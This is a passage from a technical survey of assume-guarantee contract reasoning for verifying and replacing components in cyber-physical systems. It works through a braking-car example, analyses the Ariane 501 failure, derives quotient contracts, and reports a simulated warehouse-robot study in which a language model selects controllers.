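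The condition that the product of the gains stays below 1 is the core of the small-gain theorem, a standard result in control theory about when feedback keeps signals bounded. Kim, Arcak and Seshia (2017), in *A Small Gain Theorem for Parametric Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, generalize it to contracts with adjustable parameters. For example, a contract might guarantee that if one component's error stays below p, the other's stays below some function of p. Their version also covers some temporal properties, such as a condition that keeps recurring. They used it to prove that congestion on two connected stretches of motorway is only intermittent.

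These contracts can guide design as well as verification. Al Khatib and Zamani construct a controller for each component separately so that the component satisfies its own parametric contract. They then generate the sequence of parameter values that results from connecting the components. If this sequence meets a condition similar to the small-gain condition, the connected system has a contract too.

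Someone still has to find suitable numbers, and *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2020) describes the lack of a satisfactory search method as an open difficulty. Its method applies to networks of linear systems that influence each other only weakly. The method repeatedly solves a small problem for each subsystem instead of one intractably large problem for the whole network.

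### Hypergraphs of reactive modules

To tell whether a loop closes within a single step, we need to know which inputs each of a component's outputs depends on. A graph with one node per component doesn't show this. *A Hypergraph-based Formalization of Hierarchical Reactive Modules and a Compositional Verification Method* (Ishii, 2024) uses a hypergraph, in which one edge can connect more than two nodes. The nodes are variables, and each edge is a task that reads some variables and writes others. The tasks must not form a cycle within one step. Information passes from one step to the next through stored state variables.

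One of Ishii's examples has two digital filters in a loop. Each filter receives a flag and a number, passes the flag on unchanged and computes a new number. Its contract assumes that the flag is true and that the number lies between −1 and 1, and guarantees the same of its outputs. The first filter gets its flag from the second, and the second gets its number from the first. The hypergraph shows that the filters do not form a loop within a single step, because the second filter copies a flag that the first produced at the previous step, so its flag does not depend on the number. A graph that treats each filter as a single component would show such a loop.

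The model checker Kind 2 can replace each filter with the statement "if the assumption has held so far, the guarantee holds now". This causes a false alarm for the loop. The statements allow the first filter to output a number outside the range because its incoming flag is false, and the second to output a false flag because its incoming number is outside the range. Each violation permits the other, as in the example with x and y, although the actual filters cannot behave this way.

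Ishii's method moves the wiring into a separate component called the adapter. Each filter must satisfy its contract, and the adapter must pass a single check that combines the two obligations from the previous section. Ishii uses a circular rule from Alur and Henzinger's theory of reactive modules to prove that these checks are enough even when the filters depend on each other.

Because cycles within a step are banned, engineers who replace a component in a loop have to check the new component's dependencies within each step as well as its contract. For example, a new second filter might set its flag to true exactly when the incoming number is within range. It satisfies the old contract, but its flag now depends on the number from the first filter, which in turn depends on the flag. The false alarm could then become a real failure, and Ishii's theorem does not apply because the two filters'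 tasks form a cycle.

Ishii compared the method with monolithic verification in Kind 2, with a time limit of 600 seconds:

| System | Monolithic verification | Ishii's method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 filters | 204 s | 14.9 s |
| 3 filters | No result within 600 s | 14.9 s |
| 36 filters | No result within 600 s | 15.4 s |
| Motor and controller | No result within 600 s | 3.1 s |

The time for the filters stayed nearly constant because all the filters are identical. Kind 2 had to verify only one, and adding more only enlarged the adapter. Thirty-six different filters would have taken longer. The motor example is more typical of real control systems, but it has only two components. In all the experiments, a person wrote the contracts, and they covered only safety properties.

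### Wiring diagrams and Lyapunov functions

*Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) treats the wiring as a mathematical object with its own contract. The basic components are Moore machines, which have an internal state, an update rule that computes the next state from the current state and the input, and an output that depends only on the state. An input can therefore affect the output only from the next step on, so every loop of Moore machines contains a delay. Ishii's filters are not Moore machines because they pass the flag on within the same step.

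A proof about one machine singles out a set of safe states and checks two implications:

- If the state is safe and the input meets the assumption, the next state is safe.
- If the state is safe, the output meets the guarantee.

The wiring has to pass two checks as well. The machines' guarantees and the system assumption must imply each machine's assumption, and the machines' guarantees must imply the system guarantee. Capucci and Myers prove that machines and wiring that pass their checks form a system that satisfies its contract if it starts in a safe state. A second rule transfers a proof from a simplified machine to a more detailed machine that the simplified one simulates. The theorem covers safety properties of states, and they leave a practical implementation to future work.

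They also adapt the approach to systems that move continuously and should settle at a fixed point, such as a drone holding its position in wind. The property they aim for is input-to-state stability. It means that the effect of the starting position fades, and that the remaining deviation is bounded in terms of the largest disturbance. Engineers can prove it with a Lyapunov function φ, which resembles stored energy. It is zero at the fixed point and positive everywhere else, and it must satisfy

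rate of change of φ ≤ α(disturbance) − κ(φ)

where α and κ are functions that are zero at zero and positive elsewhere, and κ grows without limit. The stored energy therefore falls whenever it is large compared with the disturbance. The advantage of this condition is that engineers can check it on the equations of motion without solving them.

When components are connected, each one's output disturbs another, which uses up some of the decay. Capucci and Myers call this loss slack, and slacks add up under composition. In their normalized form, the decay term is φ minus the total slack, and this difference must still grow steadily and without limit as φ grows. A total slack of 0.6φ leaves a decay of 0.4φ, but a total slack of 1.1φ leaves none, and the proof fails. The condition plays much the same role as requiring a loop gain below 1.

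The paper's only worked composition of this kind connects two systems in series, so it does not show how hard it would be to find suitable functions for a feedback loop. Stability also does not guarantee that a drone keeps its distance from obstacles. After a gust, a stable drone could hit a wall on the way back to its fixed point, unless the proof also bounds how far it strays.

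## When can a component be replaced without proving the whole system again?

Suppose a team has used the braking car's contracts and wiring to prove that the car is safe, and then installs a different camera. If the new camera satisfies the old camera's contract, the proof still holds, because it relied on nothing about the old camera except that contract.

In symbols, let M₁′ be the new camera, M₂ the controller and M₃ the brakes, with saturated guarantees G₁, G₂ and G₃. Each component's traces lie inside its own guarantee, so

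M₁′ ∩ M₂ ∩ M₃ ⊆ G₁ ∩ G₂ ∩ G₃

The old proof showed that A ∩ G₁ ∩ G₂ ∩ G₃ ⊆ G, so the car with the new camera keeps the system guarantee G whenever the system assumption A holds. The team only has to check that M₁′ ⊆ G₁.

### What the result takes for granted

This theorem is about sets of traces, and it applies to a real car only under four conditions. One is that the wiring stays the same. If the old camera had its own cable to the controller and the new one sends its readings over a shared network, the network can delay or lose them, and the proof has to account for that.

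The components must also influence each other only through the declared signals. Suppose the new camera software shares a processor with the controller and needs an extra 0.05 s of processor time per image. The camera may still deliver accurate readings every 0.1 s and so satisfy its contract. But if the controller has to wait for the processor, the brake command comes up to 0.05 s late, which is enough to use up the metre of guaranteed clearance. Components can also interfere through shared memory, a weak power supply or heat. Engineers can include such an influence in the proof by declaring it as a signal and adding a limit to the contracts, for example on processor time.

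The contract must hold for the physical component as well as for its model. Test results for the old camera are no evidence about the new one, even if both have the same contract.

Finally, the surroundings must still meet the system assumption. People may violate it because a component has improved. For example, if a car gets a new camera that works in fog, its owner may start driving in fog, when the road is often wet and the contract for the brakes no longer applies.

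### Three new cameras

The camera in the original calculation needed daylight. Suppose here that the old camera works in any light, as long as the lens is clean and the obstacle is in view, and that its readings are within 2 m of the true distance. Suppose also that the system contract does not assume daylight. The team considers three replacements, all of which deliver readings as often as the old camera.

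| New camera | Assumption | Guarantee | Refines the old contract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of at most 1 m in any light | Same as before | Stronger | Yes |
| Error of at most 3 m in any light | Same as before | Weaker | No |
| Error of at most 1 m in daylight only | Assumes more | Stronger by day, none at night | No |

The team can install the 1 m camera that works in any light and keep the proof. The car would stop at least 2 m from the obstacle, but the old proof guarantees only 1 m, because the controller's contract only requires braking before the true distance falls to 26 m. To prove the extra metre, the team would have to change that figure to 27 m and check the controller again.

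With the 3 m camera, the guaranteed clearance falls to 30 − 3 − 2 − 25 = 0 m.

The daylight camera is more accurate than the old one whenever its contract applies, but at night the contract allows any reading. The camera would have been an acceptable replacement in the original car, whose camera contract and system contract both assumed daylight.

An assumption that is too strong can be hard to spot. In *A Property-Based Proof System for Contract-Based Design*, Cimatti and Tonetta found one in an earlier version of the aircraft wheel-braking example. The contract for the switch between the two computers assumed that the primary stayed selected throughout, and guaranteed a short delay. They moved this condition into the guarantee, which became "if the primary stays selected, the delay is short". Exactly the same switches satisfy both versions, but the proof failed with the earlier one because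 no other component guaranteed that the primary would stay selected. Their tool almost immediately found a trace that showed the problem.

### Following a change through the graph

A new contract that does not refine the old one can still be good enough for a particular system. To find out, the team can repeat the affected proof obligations in this order:

1. Check that the new component satisfies its new contract.
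2. If the new contract refines the old one, stop.
3. If it assumes more, check that the system assumption and the other components' guarantees imply the new assumption.
4. If it guarantees less, repeat the check for every assumption that relied on the old guarantee, and for the system guarantee if that relied on it too.
5. If a check fails, change one of the contracts involved and start again at step 1 for that component.

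A weaker guarantee causes problems for the downstream components that receive the signal, and a stronger assumption does so for whatever upstream has to make it true. In both cases, the effects stop spreading where the old contracts still pass their checks.

Suppose the team wants to use the 3 m camera because it is cheap. The camera violates the controller's assumption that readings are within 2 m, so the team rewrites the controller's contract to accept errors of up to 3 m and raises the braking threshold to 31 m. The extra metre in the threshold offsets the extra metre of error, so the controller can give the same guarantee as before and the team doesn't have to recheck the brakes.

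The higher threshold also affects the system contract. The controller needs a first reading above 31 m, and the camera may understate the distance by 3 m, so the obstacle must be more than 34 m away at the first reading. The system contract required only 32 m. No component can make up the 2 m difference, so the system assumption has to change to 34 m, and somebody has to show that the car will always see obstacles from that far away.

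In a hierarchy, the checks needed after a change can be confined to the larger component that contains it. The wheel-braking system divides its limit of 10 time units into 5 for the control unit and 5 for the hydraulics. Inside the control unit, each computer may take 4 units, and the switch may add 0.25 when it passes on the primary's command or 1 when it uses the backup. A new switch that takes 0.9 units on the primary route breaks its old contract, but the route's total of 4.9 is still below 5. The team needs to repeat only one check inside the control unit, because its computers and switch have no assumptions that could fail. If new computers took 4.5 units each, the backup route would need 5.5 units and the whole system 10.5, so the team would have to save half a unit elsewhere or relax the system contract.

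In a loop, a change can come back to the component where it started, so the team has to recheck the whole loop, including the dependencies within each step.

Some contracts may change with almost every replacement. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends versioning the contracts of learned components and revising them along with the model, its training data and the conditions of use. This keeps the contracts accurate, but the team must repeat the procedure whenever a revision does not refine the previous version.

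### Refinement as safe substitution

Chilton (2013), in *An Algebraic Theory of Componentised Interaction*, defines refinement in terms of replacement. His components send messages without waiting for the receiver to be ready, and a mismatch occurs when the receiver cannot accept a message at the moment it is sent. Component Q may replace component P if Q causes no mismatch in any environment where P causes none. Q may therefore accept messages that P would not, and omit messages that P might send. Chilton shows that this is the most permissive relation that keeps systems free of mismatches, so a stricter definition would reject some safe replacements.

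The interface automata that Luca de Alfaro and Thomas Henzinger introduced in 2001 use a stricter definition of safe replacement. They describe each component by its states and transitions, and a new component qualifies only if each of its states can be matched with a suitable state of the old one. This requirement can rule out a safe replacement when the same message can lead to several states. Suppose an old route planner chooses a direction as it sends "ready", and later sends either "left" or "right". A new planner sends "ready" first and chooses afterwards. Any receiver that works with the old planner has to accept both directions after "ready", so the new planner is a safe replacement. But the new planner's undecided state has no match, because each of the old planner's states after "ready" allows only one direction. Chilton shows that the two definitions agree for components without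 such ambiguity.

A component can avoid every mismatch and still be useless, as a planner that never sends anything would be. Chilton therefore adds a stronger form of refinement for systems that have to make progress. Whenever the old component would have sent something without further input, the new one must also send something.

### Automatic checks before an upgrade

In *Verification of Evolving Software*, Chaki, Sharygina and Sinha require that the properties proved for the old system still hold after an upgrade, and that the updated part still offer every service it offered before. Their procedure checks both conditions automatically, using algorithms that learn finite-state descriptions of behaviour.

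*Dynamic Component Substitutability Analysis*, by Clarke, Chaki and colleagues, describes a program that saves work by reusing the assumptions it generated while verifying a system's previous version. The program adjusts these assumptions as needed to prove or disprove the same safety properties for the upgraded system. It can handle upgrades to several components at once, and the researchers report encouraging results on an industrial benchmark.

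*Verification of evolving software via component substitutability analysis* (Chaki, Clarke and colleagues, 2008) combines this technique with two kinds of approximation. An over-approximation includes everything a component can do and possibly more, while an under-approximation includes only things it can do but may miss some. If everything in an over-approximation of the old component also appears in an under-approximation of the new one, no old behaviour has been lost. The program can check this without an exact description of either component.

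Sery, Fedyukovich and Sharygina, in *Incremental Upgrade Checking by Means of Interpolation-based Function Summaries*, apply a similar idea to individual functions in a program. They store a logical summary of each function and use the summaries to check each new version locally, because verifying every small change from scratch would take a great deal of computation.

Most software has no written contracts to check a new component against, so *Early Identification of Incompatibilities in Multi-component Upgrades* (McCamant and Ernst, 2004) uses observed behaviour instead. While a customer runs an application with the old component, a tool called Daikon finds formulas that are true of every call it observes, such as "the argument is positive". The vendor does the same while running the new component's test suite and sends the formulas to the customer. A theorem prover then checks whether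 the vendor's tests cover the customer's use of the component, and whether the new component behaved as the old one did. If the application passes arbitrary positive numbers but the vendor tested only numbers below 100, the customer gets a warning before installing the new component.

For systems with several modules, the tool records how each module's outputs depend on its inputs and how the rest of the system has been observed to behave towards it. These records act much like guarantees and assumptions. After an upgrade, the combined behaviour of the modules must imply everything that had been observed about the surroundings of each module, old or new. McCamant and Ernst tried this on upgrades of the Linux C library, which many programs share, using 48 Unix programs. The tool found real incompatibilities that affected some programs and approved the upgrade for others that the changes did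 not affect, so no single verdict on the library would have been right for all of them.

The method is weaker than a contract proof. A warning may mean only that the vendor tested too little or fixed a bug. An upgrade that produces no warning may still be unsafe, because the formulas describe only the runs that the tool observed. In *Formalizing Lightweight Verification of Software Component Composition*, McCamant and Ernst prove, for a simplified programming language, that the check is sound for an upgrade of one component if the formulas are true of all runs. They only outline a proof for upgrades of several components.

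### Ariane 501

These checks compare a new component with an old one, so they would not have helped prevent a well-known failure of software reuse in which the component stayed almost the same but the system around it changed. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) attributes the failure to software that had worked on Ariane 4.

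The software belonged to the inertial reference system, which measured the rocket's orientation and movement for the main computer. Ariane 5 had two of these units with identical hardware and software, one active and one on standby. Part of the software aligned the sensors before launch. It had no use after lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On earlier Ariane rockets, this allowed a quick restart if the countdown stopped at the last moment, which happened once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need the feature, but its developers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

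The alignment software calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which was related to the rocket's horizontal velocity. It then converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The developers knew that seven variables could overflow when converted. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to limit the processor's workload, reasoning that these three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. This was true of the horizontal bias on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

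About 37 seconds after the command to ignite the main engine, the value became too large and the conversion failed in the standby unit. The specification required the processor to shut down after any such error. The active unit failed in the same way about 0.05 seconds later and sent diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer ordered a large correction for a deviation that had not occurred. The engine nozzles swung to their extreme positions, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

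In contract terms, the software assumed that the horizontal bias would fit into 16 bits, and nobody had shown that this held on Ariane 5. The second unit gave no protection because it relied on the same assumption during the same flight. The failure also spread through a shared resource, the processor. The alignment function was useless by then, but it shared the processor with functions that the rocket still needed, and its error shut them all down.

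The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the supplier did not test the unit on that trajectory. Engineers simulated the complete flight many times, but they used software models in place of the two real units. They justified this partly by arguing that the units had already passed their own tests. After the accident, a simulation with the real software and the actual trajectory reproduced the failure.

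Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, call this a "reuse specification error". They say the conversion routine should have had an explicit precondition, horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias, as in Eiffel, the programming language Meyer designed. They say this would "probably" have prevented the crash, mainly because reviewers would have checked every call against the precondition and noticed that Ariane 5 violated it.

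Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, replies that this precondition is wrong even though it was written with hindsight. It applies to a number that is already an integer, but the failure occurred while the software was producing that integer. It also has no lower limit, although a large negative number would have caused the same error. Garlington doubts that reviewers would have caught the problem, because the supplier's specification omitted the trajectory they needed to check the limit. He argues that a realistic test of the whole system would have exposed the failure without any precondition.

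Robert Dewar, an advocate of Ada, the language the software was written in, made a similar objection. He agreed that interface requirements should be clear but pointed out that almost any extra care in this area would have prevented the crash. Jézéquel answered that contracts were neither sufficient nor strictly necessary, but that it was necessary to check a component's specification before reusing the component in a new system.

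Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld (1998) considers Jézéquel and Meyer's argument fundamentally mistaken because the error lay in the requirements, not the program. But his conclusion is closer to theirs than to Garlington's. He argues that developers should document such limits explicitly and that safety assessors should examine them. The inquiry board recommended both explicit restrictions on the use of equipment and complete simulations with as much real equipment as possible.

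Garlington's point about the missing trajectory is the most serious objection to a precondition in the code, but it is less damaging to a contract proof of the whole rocket. Such a proof has to derive the limit on the horizontal bias from the system assumption. Engineers could not have done that without the trajectory, so they would have had to ask for the data. This would have worked only if someone had written the limit into the contract, and the developers may have seen no reason to, because they had already decided that the value could not get that large.

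## What must the requirement for a replacement component say?

The old component's contract is a safe requirement for its replacement, but it can be stricter than the system needs. Suppose the braking car's first camera guaranteed an error of at most 1 m. A new camera with an error of up to 1.5 m would break that contract, even though the controller tolerates errors of up to 2 m. Sometimes there is no old contract, because the component is new or nobody wrote one. A team may then describe only the component's own task, but a component can do that task well and still break an assumption of its neighbours.

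Damera and colleagues give the example of a warehouse robot that locates people by combining camera images with scans from a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The images and scans line up only while the robot turns slowly. The robot's local controller converts the planned route into speed and turning commands, and must follow the route without getting too close to anyone. A controller that turns the robot quickly can pass every test in which a simulator supplies the exact positions of people. On the assembled robot, those quick turns would misalign the images and scans, making the position reports that the controller relies on inaccurate.

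### The missing-component problem

The missing-component problem is to find a requirement for one component, given the system contract and the contracts of all the other components. The problem is older than contract theory, and Íncer Romeo and colleagues trace it to several fields that worked on it separately. Circuit designers asked which circuits could replace one part of a larger circuit. Philip Merlin and Gregor Bochmann worked out the specification of a missing module in a communication protocol in 1983, and control engineers looked for controllers that would make a machine behave as specified. The solutions had almost the same form, despite the different notations. An explicit formula for assume-guarantee contracts came only in 2018. Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia state in *Decomposing Specifications Using the Quotient of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* that nobody had such a formula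 before their project.

Let C₁ = (A₁, G₁) now stand for the system contract and C₂ = (A₂, G₂) for the composition of all the fixed components' contracts, both saturated. The solution is the quotient:

C₁/C₂ = (A₁ ∩ G₂, (G₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(A₁ ∩ G₂))

The missing component may assume that the system assumption holds and that the fixed components satisfy their contracts. It must ensure the system guarantee G₁ and the fixed components' assumptions A₂. The part after the ∪ only saturates the contract.

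To derive the formula, let C = (A, G) be any saturated contract for the missing component. By the definitions of composition and refinement, C and C₂ together refine C₁ if and only if

G ∩ G₂ ⊆ G₁ and A₁ ⊆ (A ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G ∩ G₂)

1. Both conditions hold automatically on traces outside A₁ ∩ G₂, so these traces place no restriction on C.
2. Inside A₁ ∩ G₂, the first condition requires every trace in G to lie in G₁. The second requires it to lie in both A and A₂.
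3. A trace outside A always lies in G, because C is saturated. By step 2, no such trace can exist inside A₁ ∩ G₂, so A must contain all of A₁ ∩ G₂.
4. The weakest contract has the smallest possible assumption, A₁ ∩ G₂, and the largest possible guarantee. That guarantee consists of G₁ ∩ A₂ and everything outside A₁ ∩ G₂.

C₂ composed with C refines C₁ if and only if C refines C₁/C₂, which is known as the universal property of the quotient. Any component that satisfies the quotient therefore completes the system correctly. Every other requirement that would work is at least as strict, so the quotient leaves the designer as much freedom as possible.

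Damera and colleagues call the conditions in A₂ preservation obligations. A fixed component may do anything once its assumption fails, so without these obligations the missing component would have to keep the whole system safe even after causing its neighbours to malfunction.

### The braking car without its camera

Suppose the braking car has its controller and brakes but no camera. The quotient requires the camera to make both components' assumptions true. The system assumption already covers the speed limit, the starting distance and the dry road, and the wiring delivers the brake command intact. The camera must therefore supply a reading every 0.1 s that is within 2 m of the true distance.

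The missing camera's error must therefore be at most 2 m. The braking calculation gives the same limit, because a larger error would reduce the guaranteed clearance to less than 1 m.

This requirement is weaker than the camera's original contract in one respect, because it assumes a dry road. A camera that loses accuracy when wet asphalt reflects light would therefore qualify.

The quotient is the weakest requirement for the given contracts, but the real car might tolerate components that it excludes. A camera that understated the distance by 3 m would only make this car brake sooner. The quotient excludes that camera because the controller's contract assumes readings within 2 m of the true distance in either direction. A more careful contract for the controller would allow more cameras.

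### Computing a usable requirement

The formula can produce a requirement about signals that the missing component never receives or sends. The software tool *Pacti* removes such signals from the requirement. In one of its examples, a system receives an input i of at most 1 and must produce an output of at most 2i + 1. An existing component turns i into an intermediate signal of at most 2i. *Pacti* computes a requirement that omits i, under which the missing component may assume an intermediate signal of at most 2 and must not add more than 1 to it.

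Another example derives a requirement for the object detector of a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The system contract sets a minimum probability of behaving correctly, which depends on the distance d, and the controller's contract relates this probability to the detection rate. The quotient requires the detector to recognize pedestrians at a rate of at least 1.02 − 0.063d, and never below 0.6. At d = 1 (in the example's units), the minimum rate is about 0.96. Beyond about d = 6.7, the system contract alone would permit a rate below 0.6, but the controller's contract assumes at least 0.6, so this preservation obligation sets the minimum.

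*Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* extends the tool to requirements that unfold over time. In its example, a car is missing the supervisor that sets its speed. If an obstacle is d metres away, the car can travel at most d − 1 metres in the next second. Its actual speed can differ from the command by up to 0.5 m/s, so the computed requirement limits the command to d − 1.5 m/s. The requirement also includes the vehicle's assumptions, for example that the command is zero in stop mode. The computation took less than a second.

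Removing signals can produce a formula outside the restricted logic, so the tool may return a stricter requirement than the exact quotient. A supervisor that satisfies this requirement is still safe, but it may exclude other safe supervisors. In tests on random problems, the step that removes signals by strengthening a formula never produced an unsound result, but it found the exact answer in only 35.3% of the nontrivial cases.

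### A warehouse robot without its controller

Damera and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated warehouse robot. The robot has to follow a 12 m route at no more than 0.5 m/s, stay at least 0.40 m away from a worker who crosses its path, and come to rest at a dock within 90 s, with a position error of at most 0.10 m. They fixed three components: perception, which reports where people are; localization, which estimates the robot's own position; and the drive, which carries out commands. Each contract limits how fast the missing controller may turn the robot, in radians per second (1 rad/s is about 57 degrees per second).

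| Fixed component | Assumption about the controller | Main guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Turns at 0.8 rad/s or less while a person is in view | Observation at most 0.40 s old, clearance overstated by at most 0.30 m |
| Localization | Turns at 1.0 rad/s or less in the 2 s before every stop | Position within 0.05 m at rest and 0.50 m while moving |
| Drive | Turns at 1.0 rad/s or less | Robot moves at most 0.02 m further than its commands allow |

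The quotient contains these three limits as preservation obligations. It also refers to the true distance from the worker, which the controller cannot observe. The researchers therefore strengthened it by hand into a requirement on the reported distance, with a margin for the report's age and error and for movement since the observation. If the robot is driving at 0.5 m/s, the observation is 0.40 s old and the next command is 0.05 s away, the reported distance must be at least 1.64 m. The researchers argued on paper that the stronger requirement refines the quotient, but their software checked this only on finite sets of sampled values and short traces.

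They compared this derived requirement with two others. The mission-only requirement described the same mission but assumed exact, current reports, so it required a reported distance of only 0.40 m. The natural-language task described the mission in words, listed all the fixed components' error bounds and turning limits, and left the designer to work out the safety margins.

The designer was a language model from the Qwen family with 27 billion parameters. It first had to write a complete controller and then a governor, which is a smaller program that corrects the commands of the robot's existing route follower. It had six attempts at each, and none passed the tests. It then had to choose from 384 ready-made governors. The study therefore shows how well the requirements screen existing controller designs, but not whether they help a language model write new ones.

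### Which designs passed

Each design had to pass 482 simulated scenarios with stand-ins for the fixed components. The stand-ins made the largest errors their contracts allow when a design was tested against the derived requirement, and no errors when it was tested against the mission-only requirement, which assumes the fixed components are perfect.

Twelve of the 384 governors satisfied the derived requirement, and all of them kept the system contract when the fixed components were at their contract bounds. Of the 112 governors that satisfied the mission-only requirement, 88 broke the system contract at those bounds.

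Much of this difference comes from the stand-ins. Damera and colleagues prove that tests with perfect neighbours cannot distinguish certain unsafe controllers from safe ones, no matter what property the tests check or how many runs they include. A perfect stand-in keeps working even if the controller turns too fast. To correct this, a team could give the stand-ins realistic errors and check the turning limits instead of computing a quotient, but it would still need the neighbours' contracts to know which errors and limits to use.

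The language model's choice under the derived requirement was one of the 12. Its choice under the natural-language task and its first choice under the mission-only requirement were also safe at the bounds. The researchers then repeated the mission-only selection 20 times and got three unsafe governors. They ran the first of these in the full simulation, with the real perception, localization and drive software in place of the stand-ins.

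| Controller | 30 ordinary episodes | Setting near the contract bounds | Closest approach to the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen under the derived requirement | 30 safe | 4 of 4 safe | 1.42 m |
| First choice, mission-only | 30 safe | Not run | 1.57 m |
| Unsafe later choice, mission-only | 30 safe | 16 of 22 safe | 0.14 m |
| Chosen under the natural-language task | 30 safe | Not run | 1.22 m |

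The ordinary episodes did not reveal the unsafe governor, which failed in only 8 of the 482 scenarios at the bounds. A controller that passes all 30 episodes could still have a failure rate of up to 9.5%, at 95% confidence.

The researchers therefore searched for a harder setting within the contracts. In the one they found, the localization error was at its limit, the worker's reported position was nearly as wrong as the perception contract allows, and the worker crossed at 0.6 m/s. With the unsafe governor, the robot came too close to the worker in 6 of 22 episodes. Each time, the fixed components had met their contracts and the robot still reached its dock. Because the researchers had searched for this setting, the 6 in 22 rate should not be read as an estimate of how often such failures would occur in a warehouse.

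The other governor's four safe episodes are weak evidence by themselves, because a governor that failed in 6 of 22 episodes on average would get through four without a failure about 28% of the time. The 482 scenarios and the argument from the contracts give stronger support for the derived requirement.

The natural-language task is harder to judge because the researchers report only one selection for it, whereas they report repeated selections for the mission-only requirement. That one selection was safe, so the study does not show that a formal requirement works better than a careful description in words. The description included the same facts about the neighbours, and these may matter more than the notation.

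### A false dock

The unsafe governor left no margin for errors allowed in neighbouring components. Damera and colleagues also built a controller that violated a neighbouring component's assumption. It spun at 1.2 rad/s and then held still before the dock, although the localization contract allows at most 1.0 rad/s before a stop. In every scenario, this controller passed the mission-only tests but failed the derived requirement.

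In all nine runs in the full simulation, localization stopped correcting its estimate after the spin. The estimate showed the robot at the dock, and the mission reported success, but the robot was 0.26 m away. A controller that the researchers wrote by hand for the derived requirement docked correctly under the same conditions. Its first version turned at 1.9 rad/s and failed the requirement, so they slowed it down.

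A second hand-written controller followed the mission-only requirement exactly, with an extra allowance of 0.20 m. It passed an early version of the mission-only tests, but in the full simulation it violated the clearance in all 30 ordinary episodes and touched the worker in 29. The researchers wrote this controller to show what the requirement permits, so it is an extreme case.

### When a neighbour's contract changes

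Replacing perception or localization may also change the requirement for the controller. Damera and colleagues changed one contract at a time and tested the 288 governors that keep no memory of earlier steps. They used an early set of 98 scenarios, so the numbers differ slightly from those for the full menu.

| Fixed components | Safe governors | Satisfy the quotient | Satisfy the derived requirement | Satisfy the mission-only requirement |
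|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original contracts | 24 | 24 | 12 | 120 |
| Observations up to 0.80 s old | 12 | 12 | 0 | 120 |
| Observations at most 0.20 s old | 24 | 24 | 12 | 120 |
| Position error of up to 0.20 m at rest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 120 |

The number of governors that satisfied the quotient matched the number of safe ones every time. The same 120 governors satisfied the mission-only requirement throughout, because that requirement does not depend on the neighbours' contracts.

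The derived requirement accepted no governor in two cases. With a position error of up to 0.20 m, no governor was safe, because the robot has to stop within 0.10 m of the dock. With older observations, 12 safe governors existed, but the safety margins that the researchers had added by hand excluded all of them. The same margins excluded half of the safe governors even under the original contracts. A team that found no acceptable design would therefore have to check whether no safe design exists or the added margins are too cautious.

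The researchers also reversed the roles, keeping the hand-written controller and treating perception as the missing component. The quotient required observations at most 0.40 s old and an error of at most 0.30 m. This time the language model wrote code that passed, and the robot kept the system contract in all 30 episodes. The first run in the full simulation had exposed a problem with a lost lidar scan that the tests did not cover, so the researchers added a scenario for it.

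### Requirements that no component can meet

The quotient formula always gives a contract, but there may be no component that satisfies it. Suppose the braking car's brakes guarantee only 7 m/s² instead of 8 m/s². The car may then need 28.6 m to stop, while the controller guarantees only that it will brake before the true distance falls to 26 m. The quotient now requires the camera to prevent a collision it cannot prevent. This requirement is met on traces where the brakes happen to perform better than guaranteed, but no camera can make that happen.

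A contract is realizable if a component could respond to every sequence of inputs that the assumption allows without ever breaking the guarantee. *Synthesis from Assume-Guarantee Contracts using Skolemized Proofs of Realizability* (2016) uses the example of a component that receives two numbers, x and y, and must output true if x ≤ y and false if x ≥ y. This contract is realizable because it assumes that x and y differ. If they could be equal, the output would have to be both true and false.

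*Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* (Gacek, Katis and colleagues, 2015) describes what can happen when nobody checks that contracts can be implemented. Six teams of graduate students wrote contracts for two software components of a microwave oven and used them to prove three safety requirements. All six teams' proofs succeeded, but only one team's contracts were implementable. Another team's contract required the remaining cooking time to fall whenever the oven was cooking, and to stay the same whenever the keypad was enabled and nobody pressed a button. No component can do both when the oven is cooking with the keypad enabled and no button pressed. No trace containing that situation satisfies the guarantees, so the proof doesn't cover it.

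The students' tool had checked that each contract was consistent, meaning that at least one run satisfied all the guarantees, so a run with the oven's keypad disabled was enough to pass. Gacek and colleagues therefore developed a check that considers every permitted input. It also revealed an error in the requirements for an aircraft's flight control computer. One rule set an output to 1 if a data link had failed, and another set it to 0 if the link reported a certain component as failed. The rules conflicted if a failed link sent such a report. The engineers who wrote the requirements and those who formalized them had all missed the conflict. The remedy was to assume that a failed link sends no such report, which the rest of the system must then ensure.

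Of the 20 contracts in the case studies, the program found 11 realizable and 7 unrealizable, in less than two seconds each. It reached no answer for the other two within 1,000 seconds. No algorithm can decide realizability for every contract of this kind.

Damera and colleagues checked their robot's requirement only for consistency. This may not be enough, because the turning limit for localization applies to the two seconds before a stop. A controller that was turning faster than the limit when a worker suddenly appeared could not stop without violating it. Their hand-written controller avoids this problem by never turning faster than 0.8 rad/s. It met the whole requirement in the test scenarios and in 30 episodes of the full simulation, which is good evidence, but not proof, that the requirement is realizable.

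Another approach is to construct component contracts that are realizable from the start. *Layering Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Hierarchical System Design* (Filippidis and Murray, 2018) describes an algorithm that constructs such contracts and selects which signals each component can observe. The selection matters because a contract that is realizable when the controller sees the worker's true position may be unrealizable when it sees only a delayed report.

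## How well has the method scaled on conventional software and control systems?

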